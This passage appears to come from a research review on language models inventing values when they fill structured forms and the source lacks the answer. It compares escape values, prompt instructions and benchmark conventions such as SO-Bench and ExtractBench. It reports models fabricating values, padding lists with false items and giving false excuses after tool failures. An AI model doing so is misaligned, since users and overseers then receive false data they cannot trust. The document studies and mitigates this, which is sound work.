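Part of the improvement comes from the ordinary prompt, which told the models to fill in their "best numeric estimate" for each field. A model that does so is following instructions, so the rates near 100% are weak evidence of what it would do without that instruction.

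The more important difference is in what the prompt against guessing allowed. It told the models to write "REFUSE" for any value they could not determine, and nothing in the format prevented them. The models therefore had an instruction and an escape value together. Usman tested the two separately, either offering escape values without the instruction or giving the instruction with a form that had no escape values. Barali and Paudel combined them, with less success:

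| Test | Told what to do if data are missing | Escape value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usman, form with escape values | No | Yes | Haiku fabricated in 58% of forms |
| Usman, instruction with required fields | Yes | No | No change for four of six models |
| Ali and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Haiku fabricated 0 of 240 values |
| Barali and Paudel | Yes | Yes | Padded lists fell from 90.1% to 51.0% |

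Haiku appears in two of these tests, which makes the comparison more informative, but the tasks were very different. A person's mood looks easy to guess, while a position in the genome obviously has to be looked up. The combination isn't always enough. Barali and Paudel let models write "N/A" under an enforced minimum length, but half of the lists still contained false items. Most of the padding was real text from the document. When asked for three requests from an email that contained one, Qwen3.5 9B supplied a background remark and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

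Other research supports the idea that models need a named alternative to answering. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that returned unusable data. The model invented a value or gave a false excuse in 14.1% of cases. Adding an instruction to check the data reduced this to 6.5%, and also requiring the answer to begin with a line reading either "OK" or "FAILED" reduced it to 0.9%. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested models on rating a patient's pain from an uninformative transcript. Removing the explicit permission to abstain made the smallest model fabricate about six times as often.

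Ali and colleagues don't consider their prompt a guarantee against invented values, even for the two models that invented nothing. With 240 values per model, the true rate of invention could still be as high as 1.6%. Their solution is software that supplies every number from a tool and marks what it can't calculate as unknown. With it, no model invented anything, but Qwen2.5 1.5B resolved only 27% of the fields, compared with more than 80% for the larger models.

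### Two conventions for missing data

Designers also disagree about what a correct record looks like when the source contains no answer. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, a test from Apple in which models extract data from images, give models a fixed default for each type of field. If the schema doesn't specify a default of its own, these are the main ones:

| Type of field | Default in SO-Bench | Recognisable as missing? |
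|---|---|---|
| Text | # | Yes |
| Date | 1970-01-01 | Usually |
| Number | 0 | Only if 0 is impossible |
| Yes or no | false | No |
| Fixed list | The first value listed | No |

The same prompt tells models never to hallucinate values. The two rules are compatible if everyone who uses the data knows the defaults and can recognise them. That is true of "#" but not of the defaults in the last two rows. If a medical form asks whether the patient is allergic to penicillin and the document doesn't mention it, the record will read "false".

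When a field accepts only a fixed list of values, the result can depend on their order. Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer messages, of which 5,400 are positive, 3,600 are negative, and 1,000 express no sentiment. If the schema lists "positive" first, those 1,000 also count as positive, and the company reports 64% satisfaction. If it lists "negative" first, the figure is 54%. If the missing values are null, the company can leave those messages out and get the correct figure, which is 60% of the 9,000 that express a sentiment.

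Ferguson and colleagues take the opposite approach in ExtractBench. They distinguish between fields that contain a value, fields that contain null, and fields that are absent from the output. Leaving out a field when the document has a value for it is an omission, and supplying a value when the correct answer is null is a hallucination. They separate the two errors because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination adds false information. "Positive" for order 4471 would be a hallucination under this rule but the correct answer under SO-Bench's.

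The ExtractBench convention is better wherever the schema permits null. SO-Bench's rules make sense for a schema that nobody can change, since they at least make the filler predictable. A developer who knows the rules can search for dates in 1970 to find it.

### What designers can do

The easiest fix is to add an escape value, such as "not stated", to every required list. "Neutral" or "mixed" would be inaccurate for the customer who wrote about order 4471, because each describes an opinion and the customer didn't give one. The prompt should also explain when to use the escape value, since the tests above suggest that many models need both the value and the explanation.

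Putting a status field before the value may also help, because once the model has written "not stated", the sentiment it writes next is more likely to be consistent with that. This is an inference from Sethi and colleagues' result, in which the status line came first; they did not test this with forms.

Designers can also remove fields that a task doesn't need and avoid minimum lengths for lists. Barali and Paudel report that 7.7% of 9,542 real schemas required at least one entry in a list, which a model can't supply honestly if the document has none. Designers can also test their own system with a few dozen messages that they know lack the answer, and count how often the model uses the escape value. A test on someone else's form is a poor substitute, as Usman's results for Sonnet show.

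### What is left to the model

If the schema has an escape value, the model should use it when the source gives no answer. If a required field accepts free text, the model can write that the information is missing. If the developer has specified a default, such as the first value in the list, the model can follow it, because the people who will use the data have chosen how to handle the gap.

The hard case is a fixed list with no escape value and no instructions. When the schema is only part of the prompt, a structured refusal is usually the best response. The company loses one record, which a person can check, but doesn't get a false one. Filling the form is defensible when a wrong value would do little harm and a broken record would do a lot, but the developer, not the model, should have chosen the default. When constrained decoding enforces the schema, the model can't mark the value as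 unknown. It will write "positive" or "negative" for order 4471 however well it interprets the message, and only the designer can change that.
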